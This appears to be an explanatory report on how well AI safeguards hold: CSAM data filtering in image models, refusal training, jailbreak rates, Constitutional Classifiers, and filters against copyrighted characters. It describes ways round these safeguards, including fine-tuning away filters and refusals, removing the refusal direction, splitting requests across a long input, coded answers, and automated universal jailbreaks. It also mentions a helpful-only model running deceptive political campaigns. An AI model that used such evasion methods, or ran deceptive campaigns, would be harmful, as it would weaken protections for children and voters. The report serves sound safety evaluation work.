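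The researchers used a child wearing glasses as a lawful proxy for abuse imagery. Both combine a child with a second feature that changes how the person looks. The researchers left glasses in the training data and tested whether a model that had seen very few children could still draw a child wearing them.

The researchers recruited 1,135 people online to judge the results, because even humans disagree about whether a generated face belongs to a child. Each person saw 12 images from one experiment and rated, from −3 to 3, how confident they were that each image showed a child wearing glasses. At least three people rated every image, and a rating counted as a success if the person was at least slightly confident.

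Filtering lowered the success rate, but not by enough to matter to a determined person. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a user needed 12 attempts with the filtered CC3M model and 9 with the filtered LAION-Face model, implying that roughly 23% and 30% of single attempts succeeded. An automated search for better prompts cut the number of attempts to 9 and 7. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), a summary from the German research centre CISPA, puts the added effort at up to about ten attempts.

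The number of pictures of children left after filtering made little difference. The filtered LAION-Face data contained over fifty times as many children as the filtered CC3M data, yet the user needed only three fewer attempts. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose. It suggests that a somewhat better detector would not change the outcome much, and that a filter would have to remove nearly every picture of a child before prompting became difficult.

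The filter had a clearer effect on age. The children drawn by the unfiltered models looked between seven and eight years old on average, while those drawn by the filtered models looked about 15, possibly because the filtered models relied largely on what they had learned about adults. A sexual image of a 15-year-old is still abuse imagery, so the higher apparent age does not solve the problem. Some pictures from filtered models also looked more like paintings or dolls than photographs, but this depended on the dataset and the wording.

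### Fine-tuning and the perfect filter

Anyone who can alter the weights can undo most of the effect of filtering. The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, which took 16 minutes on one processor. The CC3M model then needed only one more attempt than the unfiltered model to produce a child wearing glasses, and the LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts. The children still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models. The fine-tuning pictures did not have to show children wearing glasses, because the models could already draw glasses.

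Filtering made no measurable difference when the team adapted models to depict a particular child, using three child actors who were unknown to the models. Only five members of the research group judged these images, so this result rests on far fewer ratings than the others. The team considered it unethical to show the images to paid strangers without the children's consent.

To check whether imperfect detection explained these failures, Creţu and colleagues looked for a case in which the filter had missed nothing. They chose a Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained, so its training data could not have included the character. They prompted the model with the character's name and 20 written descriptions, five times each, and never got the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 outputs showed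 it wearing glasses.

This is good evidence that even a perfect filter fails once someone can fine-tune the model, but weaker evidence that it would stop people who can only write prompts. The character has an unusual design that a model is unlikely to assemble from other pictures, whereas a child resembles an adult in most respects. A model trained without images of children might still produce something close to one from images of small or young-looking adults, but nobody has trained a model that could settle this.

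### Damage to innocent subjects

Children appear in photographs with parents, toys and playgrounds, so a filter that removes images of children also removes many images of those things. The researchers asked each model for 50 pictures of a playground, a woman and a mother, and had people rate the results.

The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at drawing playgrounds. Every picture in that dataset contains a face, and most faces in playground pictures are children's, so the filter probably removed nearly all of those pictures. The filtered CC3M model was not clearly worse, because more than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people and enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained.

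The models could still draw mothers easily, but the mothers looked different. As expected, the babies that often accompanied them disappeared. The mothers also looked about 12 years older in the CC3M models and 9 years older in the LAION-Face models. The LAION-Face models' pictures of both women and mothers looked like paintings more often than before.

Some of this damage might have come from the harmless pictures that the filter removed by mistake, so the team trained another pair of models with more selective detectors. The mothers drawn by the new LAION-Face model no longer looked significantly older, but the new CC3M model became worse at drawing playgrounds. Standard measures of image quality did not show most of these effects because they average over many subjects, so a developer who checked only the overall quality score might conclude that the filter had done no harm.

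OpenAI had faced a similar problem with sexual content. Its filters for DALL·E 2 removed about 5% of the training images, most of which broke no rule. They made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in captions and "man" only 6% less frequent, perhaps because the original data showed women in sexualised settings more often. In the test with two GLIDE models, the one trained on filtered data drew almost only men when asked for a chief executive.

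The company corrected this by giving some of the remaining pictures more influence in training. A small classifier estimated how much likelier each picture was to come from the original dataset than from the filtered one, and a picture that was four times as likely counted four times. The changes in both words' frequency then shrank to about 1%. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that for the next model the company relaxed its broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic material, partly to reduce the bias against images of women. Reweighting might also help with mothers and playgrounds if enough pictures of them survive the filter.

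### How far the results carry

Creţu's team trained models that were small and old-fashioned by commercial standards. The models used the design of Stable Diffusion 1, from 2022, and produced images only 256 pixels wide. The researchers expect filtering to work even less well for larger models, because a filter with the same detection rate misses more images of children in a bigger dataset, and a better model combines concepts more easily. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also trained only the part of the model that removes noise and used a ready-made text encoder from a system trained on unfiltered data. Developers commonly do this to save money, so the test reflects normal practice, but it doesn't show how a fully filtered system would behave.

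The real number of attempts could also be higher than 12. The proxy only adds glasses to a face, while abuse imagery involves bodies and poses, and that combination may be harder for a model to generate. The researchers treat a handful of attempts as evidence that a safeguard is too weak, but they would not treat a large number as evidence that it is strong enough, since offenders may be patient, share computing costs and use several accounts.

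Evidence on newer models is indirect. *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models* tested six prominent models with prompts that specified adults. Age-estimation software classified some of the people generated by each model as under 18, most often for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. Such software makes mistakes, and the study did not test filtering. But if a model cannot reliably generate only adults when asked, a user who wants lawful sexual images of adults could get an illegal one.

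Developers could also try to erase a concept after training, which costs far less than retraining. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 small updates to steer a finished model away from nudity, and found this about as effective as retraining on filtered data. *On the Limitations of Concept Unlearning as a Mitigation Strategy* (2026), a Princeton thesis, tested several such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. The methods removed "child" much less effectively than ordinary objects, and did even worse when the prompts were more detailed.

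### The case for filtering as one layer

Child-safety groups still recommend data filtering, and their claims for it are more modest than the ones Creţu's team refuted. The main guidance is *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which the child-protection organisation Thorn wrote with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human and several technology companies. It recommends that developers avoid data sources known to contain abuse imagery, and that they detect, remove and report any such imagery in their data. It also recommends that developers of open models keep pictures, video and audio of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. The stated aim is to make misuse harder and to reduce the chance that a harmless prompt produces abuse imagery. The guidance describes its measures as one part of a response that also needs police, governments and services for survivors.

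Removing actual abuse imagery is worthwhile even if a model can compose such images without it, because possessing it is a crime and a model trained on it might reproduce a picture of a real victim. The new evidence matters more for the advice to separate children from sexual content, which developers can follow in two ways. Removing the sexual content leaves pictures of mothers and playgrounds in the data, but sexual content is hard to define, and Stable Diffusion 2 shows how much can get through a filter. Removing the children is easier to define but does more harm to ordinary use. A developer could also filter both, which should further weaken the model's ability to combine them, but no published experiment has measured the effect.

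Thorn has since reviewed companies' progress, using figures the companies supplied. Its *Safety by Design* (2025) reports that several leading developers had filtered training datasets for abuse material. Thorn warns that general adult-content filters can miss signs specific to child abuse, and that more companies need measures against composition. It also recommends the same data cleaning for open-weight models as for closed ones. According to Koltermann, Creţu criticises companies that publicly support such recommendations without disclosing which measures they have adopted or how well they work.

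A weak filter can help more alongside other safeguards than it does alone. Suppose it reduces the success rate of a single attempt from 80% to 23%, roughly as in the CC3M experiment. Alone, the filter raises the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success from 2 to 12. Now suppose the model runs on a company's servers, where a prompt classifier and an output detector together stop 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The filter then raises the number from about 370 to about 1,300, and each extra attempt gives the company another chance to notice the user and close the account. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and Creţu and colleagues tested filtering only by itself. A user who downloads the model can run it without the classifier and detector, and so needs only 12 attempts, or two or three after 16 minutes of fine-tuning.

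## How far does refusal training hold without other safeguards?

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the ability to fulfill them in place, whereas a data filter is supposed to keep that ability out of the model.

### How a model learns to decline

After its initial training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a dangerous question as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), a study of where refusals arise inside a model, lists the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Each refusal example adjusts the weights slightly to make such a refusal more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, a second model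 learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as rewards. Constitutional AI uses a model to do much of the judging, based on a written list of principles. Preference optimisation trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

These corrections change how the model responds, but they don't require it to forget anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates this. The two products share the same weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards. To measure what the model can do, Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" variant with less training in harmlessness. In a simulated social network, this variant ran deceptive political campaigns and scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios. The fully trained versions refused the tasks.

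A model's tendency to refuse may partly predate its safety training. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked the components that produce refusals in an open model, Llama-3-8B, and found a working set of them before any safety training. The set then changed gradually as training went on. The early components may have come from ordinary web text, which contains many examples of people declining requests.

### The thin-layer hypothesis

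Many researchers suspect that refusal training changes a model's behaviour only shallowly and leaves its abilities intact. The most direct evidence is that a little fine-tuning can undo it. According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), earlier experiments made trained models comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning them on as few as ten hostile examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. By contrast, the models in *Deep Ignorance*, whose training data had been filtered, withstood thousands of training steps on text close to the forbidden subject.

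One explanation is that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that begins as a refusal tends to continue as one. If the answer begins by complying with the request, the training has much less influence over the rest.

Refusals also depend on a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) collects studies that traced them to 50 attention heads (units that pass information between words) in Llama models, or to 5% of neurons that accounted for over 90% of the effect. In one study, interfering with a single neuron bypassed the refusals. Other researchers found a single direction in the model's internal activations with a similar role. *Localizing Safety Alignment* reports that removing this direction suppresses refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

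A third explanation is the amount of data. The initial training set is far larger than the safety set. *Beyond Safe Data* cites a theoretical analysis predicting that further training will disturb the effects of the safety set first because it is smaller, and the model will then drift back toward its earlier behaviour.

But fine-tuning may not erase everything that safety training taught. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) draws on evidence that a model can still represent a request as harmful while it complies. If so, fine-tuning damages the link between recognising harm and refusing, which developers might be able to protect during fine-tuning. *SafeEvo* also found several only partly overlapping sets of components that could each produce refusals, which fits poorly with the idea that refusal depends on one neuron.

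All of this evidence comes from people who could change or inspect the model's weights. Most users of a hosted model can only send it prompts, so a developer cannot infer from the ease of fine-tuning how well refusals withstand a clever prompt.

### The 14% baseline

For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic automatically generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, based on many of the most effective attacks then known and on some aimed at classifiers. It ran them on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With no classifiers around the model, 86% of the prompts succeeded. Adding classifiers cut the success rate to 4.4%.

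The 14% refusal rate was measured on advanced attacks, so it can't serve as an estimate for ordinary use. Most people never send a jailbreak, and many who want something forbidden probably just ask for it. Anthropic also chose types of attack that were already known to work, which raises the attacks' success rate. The figure is more informative about someone who has a collection of such attacks. If that person drew two prompts at random from Anthropic's set, at least one would succeed about 98% of the time.

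### Newer models without their classifiers

Refusals of plain requests are far more reliable. Anthropic tested its September 2026 model on harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the classifiers and monitoring that it uses in production. A separate test gave the models coding tools and 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, along with 61 permitted ones. (A newer version has been available since November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

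| Measure | Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely, model alone | 94.67% | 96.34% | 96.67% |
| Same, with the chat service's instructions | 99.53% | 98.54% | 99.20% |
| Harmless requests refused, model alone | 0% | 0.09% | 0.59% |
| Same, with the chat service's instructions | 0.34% | 0.47% | 1.54% |
| Malicious coding requests refused | 90.3% | 83.6% | 90.7% |
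| Permitted coding requests completed | 98.4% | 99.7% | 96.9% |

The instructions in the second and fourth rows are a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before every conversation. Without any classifier, it reduced Fable 5.1's unsafe answers from 5.33% to 0.47% but caused a few more false refusals. The coding results show a similar trade-off, since Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests and completed the most permitted ones. In an earlier comparison, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

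Training can also make refusals harder to break, according to OpenAI's figures. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence against the strongest version of the thin-layer hypothesis, which holds that better training would hardly help.

Part of Astra's gain over earlier GPT models may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports fixed jailbreak tests of the model without its production safeguards. The attacks in these tests were designed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models are bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had kept out of Astra's training.

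The company also tried attackers that adapt over several turns, and counted a success only if Astra withstood every one of a given number of attempts. This standard is demanding, because a model that resists 91.5% of attempts would withstand ten in a row only 41% of the time, if the attempts were independent. Astra again did better than its predecessors.

Because Anthropic and OpenAI ran most of these tests on the model alone, the results don't show how much classifiers would add. The clearest recent comparison is still SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra. With its biological classifiers switched off, the model refused almost no requests on one narrow subject. OpenAI's updated version no longer had that weakness, at least on the requests tested.

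Anthropic reports results with and without extra safeguards for prompt injection, which is a different problem from a user making a forbidden request. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Adding detectors for hidden instructions cut its success rate against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05% of attempts. The number of scenarios with at least one success fell less sharply, from 31 to 18.

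### What a model can do that a filter can't

A filter can only pass or block a text, whereas a model can write a different answer. When a user asked for a scene in a novel with a deceptive phone call about polling places, Anthropic's model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, which would have worked just as well in a real call. Blocking the whole request to prevent the script would have left a novelist without the scene.

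The model also reads the whole conversation. OpenAI tests this with conversations about violence and self-harm in which the danger is apparent only from the sequence of messages. An exchange classifier can also detect some of these cases, but it requires running another program. Refusal training can also teach the model to treat users differently. OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary when the system flags an account as high-risk.

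A model can also refuse a request and still provide some help with it. Anthropic found that its model sometimes declined the explicit request but then gave closely related practical details. This happened mostly with illegal drugs, and many of the flagged answers discouraged their use. In another case, the model kept refusing to build a list of invented political supporters while describing how someone could build one.

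### Inconsistency and false refusals

Refusals depend on wording and on what came earlier in the conversation. Fable 5.1 handled 99.90% of single harmful requests about child safety properly, but behaved properly throughout only 84% of longer conversations on the subject. The second test is harder because one bad answer makes the whole conversation count as a failure. Anthropic's reviewers saw the model help before establishing what the user wanted, or relax a limit it had already set. Academic and historical framings also made it somewhat more compliant. With the chat service's system prompt, the child-safety figure rose to 100%.

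Some of these conversations involved requests for help building systems that make or spread child abuse imagery or intimate images of people without their consent. The model gave some technical help in a small number of cases, and did so less often when Anthropic added outside classifiers.

Differences between languages are harder to see in the overall figures. Fable 5.1's 94.67% combines results from Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. If the model handled 96% of requests safely in six of these languages and only 87% in the seventh, the average would still be about 94.7%. The rate could be even lower in languages that weren't tested.

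False refusals used to be a bigger problem. In OpenAI's 2025 test of its GPT-4o image generator, refusals by the chat model more than doubled false refusals. The table shows zero false refusals for Fable 5.1, which is a large improvement for text, although the test used a fixed set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Security work is a harder test because the permitted and forbidden tasks look so alike, and the model still failed to complete 1.6% of the permitted ones.

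### Erasing concepts from image models

A chat model in front of an image generator can refuse in words. The image model always produces a picture, so developers train it to draw something harmless instead. Some of this safety fine-tuning closely resembles refusal training. Ahn and Jung's *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* describes one method that uses reinforcement learning, with rewards based partly on a nudity detector, and another that pushes sexual pictures toward a blurred mosaic but also spoils some innocent ones.

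Concept erasure targets a particular subject. The method of Gandikota and colleagues compares a diffusion model's predictions with and without the forbidden word, then retrains the model so that the word no longer makes it more likely to draw that subject. Other methods train the model to treat the forbidden word as a substitute. To erase the film character R2-D2, for example, a developer can train the model to respond to the name as it would to "robot".

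In later tests, erased concepts often came back. Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024) compared seven erasure methods in *Espresso* and found that no single method removed the concept reliably while also preserving other pictures and withstanding prompts designed to recover it. The model had evidently kept much of what it needed to draw the subject. One likely reason is that the weights involved in a concept are spread through many layers of the drawing network, so removing them all damages pictures of other subjects.

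Ahn and Jung therefore changed only the text encoder. They trained it to move its numerical representation of a sexual prompt toward that of a harmless one, while leaving the representations of harmless prompts unchanged. The training takes 90 seconds and adds no computation when the model generates a picture. On benchmark prompts, a detector found 16 exposed body parts in pictures from the altered Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 851 from the original and 105 after Gandikota's method. These counts include feet and bellies, which made up most of the 16.

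Ahn and Jung report that hostile prompts succeeded in 0.52% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but 9.47% on the newer FLUX.1. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need 575 attempts on the older model for a 95% chance of success, and only 31 on the newer one. Both rates are well below those of the best earlier defences they tested. But the drawing network is unchanged, so it can still make the prohibited pictures, just as a language model that has learned to refuse can still produce what it refuses.

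## Is it better to check the question or the answer?

Developers use separate classifiers to catch what a model's refusal training misses. Checking the prompt stops most plain requests for forbidden content, but for disguised requests, the best results so far come from classifiers that check the question and the answer together.

### From a written list to a classifier

Anthropic builds its Constitutional Classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to allow and content to block. In the version for chemical weapons, the blocked content includes topics such as acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed content includes common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. It also includes forging identity documents, because other safeguards should handle offences unrelated to chemical weapons.

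A language model without safety training then writes requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. A second step removes examples in which the model refused by accident. Other programs translate and paraphrase the rest, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, while keeping the meaning. Anthropic then fine-tunes a language model to distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones. The training data also includes harmless examples from outside contractors, so that the classifier learns what ordinary use looks like.

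The main advantage is speed. When testers find a weakness or the policy changes, the developer can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without collecting and labelling new data by hand. The allowed side of the list is needed to limit false refusals, since a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may treat all chemistry as forbidden.

### Stopping an answer partway

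Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output detector that checked only complete answers would either act too late or force the service to hold back every answer until it was finished. Anthropic therefore trained its detector to estimate, after each token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. In training, every partial answer had the same label as the complete answer. The system cuts the answer off as soon as the estimate passes a threshold.

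One high estimate ends an answer, even if later text would have shown the answer to be harmless. Anthropic allowed for this during training by gradually switching from scoring the estimate at each token to scoring the highest estimate so far.

A detector of this kind can still act too late. When Anthropic checked 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the classifiers let 330 through completely, and the output detector stopped another 117 only after harmful content had appeared. In an early test, a bug in the surrounding software sent users up to 128 more tokens after the detector had flagged an answer, which made one report look like a universal jailbreak.

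### What each check adds

To compare the layers, Anthropic ran a random sample of its red-teaming prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 14% succeeded against the refusal-trained model alone. Adding a prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding an output detector reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low because red-teamers had often changed the question so much that even a model without safety training gave a useful answer to only 16% of the prompts.

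The prompt classifier removed most of the successful attacks, but it acted first, and the comparison did not include an output detector alone. The output detector had an advantage on another test, where it did better on jailbreak styles missing from the training data than on familiar ones. Anthropic suggests that a new disguise makes the prompt look unfamiliar, while the forbidden answer may still look much like other forbidden answers. Some of the stranger prompts also led to poor answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

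*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, November 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown. Jev is a model that returns a probability for whatever judgement a developer specifies, such as whether a text is harmful. The researchers placed it around a small open language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones, many of which sound alarming. Without Jev, Qwen answered 527 of the harmful prompts. With Jev as a simple prompt classifier, it answered 17, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3 to 27.

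In a second design, Jev blocked only the prompts it scored as most dangerous and let the least suspicious ones through. For those in between, the model wrote an answer and Jev checked it without seeing the prompt. The table shows what happened to each prompt.

| Prompts | Blocked at the prompt | Refused by the model | Blocked at the output | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, 520 harmful | 510 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
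| XSTest, 200 harmful | 151 | 7 | 5 | 37 |
| XSTest, 250 harmless | 1 | 3 | 6 | 240 |

The prompt check did nearly all the blocking. The output check stopped seven answers to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. But it examined only 79 answers, all to prompts that Jev had found hard to judge, so these counts don't show how much it could have caught alone.

Waiting for the answer avoided some refusals of harmless requests. The simple prompt classifier blocked a question asking what suicide is, whereas the second design let the model answer and found the answer harmless. Overall, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 27 to 10, but answers to harmful ones rose from 17 to 40.

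A developer could have got a better tradeoff by adjusting the threshold of the simple prompt classifier. With a more lenient setting, it also refused 10 harmless prompts but let the model answer only 33 harmful ones. Tuning all the thresholds of the second design together gave it a small lead again. But the lead disappeared when the researchers tuned both designs on part of the data and tested them on the rest, and the tuned second design did not use the output check at all.

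This is fair evidence that an output check adds little when prompts are plainly worded, but the check had few chances to help in this set-up. The answers came from a small model and were limited to 120 tokens. The study also counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as "answered". When 40 such answers from the unprotected model were checked by hand, six were safe. Some of the answers that passed the output check may therefore have been harmless, while the harm in others may have been clear only when they were read with the question.

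### Plain prompts and attackers who adapt

Results on fixed prompts depend heavily on which prompts the testers choose. Jev gave the AdvBench prompts an average harm score of 0.98 out of 1, so almost any threshold would catch them. The harmful XSTest prompts averaged 0.87. With the second design, the model answered 0.6% of the AdvBench prompts and 18.5% of the harmful XSTest prompts, although nobody had written either set to get past Jev.

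A classifier that misses one wording in 200 scores 99.5% on a fixed test, but an attacker who wants forbidden material needs to find only one wording it misses. A careful attacker also learns from each blocked attempt.

The same problem affects tests on known jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks against several filters and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack. But the attacks had been designed to overcome a model's refusals, and most of their inventors had not had to get past a filter. Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (July 2026) that a new classifier blocked a particular jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". That helps against people who copy the technique, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would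 block a new one.

Anthropic also used a fixed set of prompts to measure the fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. Tests with people who could adapt their attacks were more informative.

In the first of these, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that made a prototype answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, too many for practical use.

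In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it, over more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and another came close.

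The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas on a live service it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them. In Anthropic's example, an attacker completes each step with probability 0.95 when the help is fully detailed and 0.5 when it has half the detail. If the classifiers allow full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, the chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of completing 50 steps is then 0.95^50, or about 8%, without classifiers and 0.77^50, or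 about two in a million, with them. The probabilities are assumptions, and a real attacker could repeat a failed step, but the example shows why a jailbreak that works on one question in ten is much less dangerous than one that works on all of them.

### What gets past two separate checks

Measurements by Xin and colleagues suggest that prompt classifiers and output detectors don't fail independently, and that an attacker's chance of getting past both is therefore higher than the product of their failure rates. The table covers three automated attacks on an open model, Mistral-7B, each of which succeeded at least 94% of the time without a filter. Xin and colleagues used the same filter, LlamaGuard, on both the prompt and the answer.

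| Attack | Caught at the prompt | Caught at the answer | Missed by both | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 67% | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| PAIR | 87% | 76% | 9% | 3% |
| TAP | 87% | 69% | 8% | 4% |

The two checks missed the same attack two to three times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. One likely reason is that when the same filter is used for both, a topic it doesn't recognise as harmful in the prompt may also get past it in the answer.

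Attackers can also exploit the fact that the prompt and the answer are checked separately. In further tests of its first classifiers, Anthropic found two kinds of attack that did this. In the first, the attacker spreads a forbidden request over a long, mostly harmless input. No single part looks dangerous, so the prompt classifier lets it through, and the model puts the parts together. In the second, the model writes an answer that looks harmless by itself because its real meaning depends on something in the prompt. An output detector that checks only the answer can't recover that meaning.

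Anthropic had partly anticipated the second problem and had trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up a code between the user and the model. The output detector therefore relied on the prompt classifier to catch such codes, and an attacker who got one past the classifier had a good chance of getting past the detector too.

Disguising a question makes the model less able to answer it, because the model has to handle the disguise as well. Anthropic tested this on multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, where guessing would score about 25%. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%. One attack of this kind cut its score to 32.3%, little better than guessing, but another cut it only to 49%, so other attackers may find disguises that preserve still more of the model's ability.

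### Reading the question and answer together

In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, that replaces the separate checks with an exchange classifier. It first judges the prompt alone, then, as the model writes, judges each new part of the answer together with everything before it. A request scattered over a long input often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it. A disguised answer is also easier to recognise beside the prompt that explains the disguise. Anthropic found that its existing prompt classifier could already judge exchanges without special training.

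Red-teamers tested four designs with eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Because some designs received many more attacks than others, the main measure is the number of these vulnerabilities per thousand red-teaming queries.

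| Design | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt classifier and output detector | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

In the third design, a classifier that uses less compute selects exchanges for a closer look. The production system does this first screening with a probe, which reads the model's internal activations.

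Red-teamers found less than half as many vulnerabilities per query against the exchange classifier as against the separate checks. These rates are far lower than the attack success rates elsewhere because they count how often red-teamers discovered a working method, and anyone who has one can use it repeatedly. Four of the 13 methods that beat the separate checks worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one method worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

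The counts are too small to establish the size of the improvement. If the first two designs were equally strong, the exchange classifier would have had between three and four of the 15 vulnerabilities on average, given its share of the queries, and two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The three designs with exchange classifiers had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries altogether. If the discoveries were independent, a gap that large between these designs and the separate checks would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. This is better evidence, but the last two designs also used newer classifiers, and their red-teamers had different rewards and some different questions.

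Context may not explain the whole gain either. The exchange classifier used a larger language model than the old output detector, and Anthropic had found in earlier work that larger classifiers resist attacks better. A test of two classifiers of equal size, only one of them given the prompt, would separate the effect of context from the effect of size.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the production system and no universal jailbreak. Participants in the same programme had also found no fully successful universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but expert red-teamers outside the programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. The production system's result therefore partly reflects who was attacking it.

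### When the context matters

A prompt classifier is most useful when the request shows what the user wants and no answer would be acceptable. Recognising a sensitive topic also lets a company do something other than refuse. For example, when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards sent queries on some topics to a less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

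An output detector is most useful when harmless wording can produce a forbidden result that is recognisable without the conversation. For example, a detector can recognise a famous cartoon character in a picture whatever the user typed. Hazardous biology and hacking more often require checking both the prompt and the answer, because the user's purpose matters and the prompt can change what the words in the answer refer to.

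Some misuse becomes visible only over a longer period. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the whole conversation after each answer. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it does not account for harm that both missed. The assessment comes too late to withhold the answer just given, but it can direct human reviewers to a user. Since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

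Even a classifier that reads the full exchange judges one conversation at a time, while an attacker can learn from thousands of blocked attempts. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers. It recommends that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many interactions. The attack took months to develop and used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and Anthropic has since added countermeasures.

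## Can filters stop copyrighted characters that nobody names?

The simplest way for an image service to filter out copyrighted characters is to block every request that contains a character's name. A list of names is a crude prompt classifier, but it costs almost nothing to run, and the company can add a name as soon as an owner complains. However, an image model can also draw a famous character from a general description, so people can get one without naming it, sometimes unintentionally.

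### Two ordinary words

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. It tested five image models and one video model on 50 popular characters from superhero films, animation and video games, a set now known as CopyCat. Most of its results are for Playground v2.5, an open image model. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, judged whether each output showed the intended character. GPT-4V's answers matched human judgement 82.5% of the time.

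Playground drew about 30 of the 50 characters when prompted with their names, and 24 when given 60-word descriptions that left the names out. Those descriptions were the most promising of 100 per character, but even the least promising ones produced 16 characters. Five keywords worked almost as well as a full description, and 20 worked better. In the most extreme case, two general words, one for a form of entertainment and one for a trade, consistently produced Nintendo's Mario.

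The most effective keywords were the ones that appear most often with the character's name in the captions of LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web pictures. He and colleagues suspect that models learn to connect a character with the words people usually use about it. If most training pictures that match a pair of words show Mario, a model given those words will most likely produce Mario.

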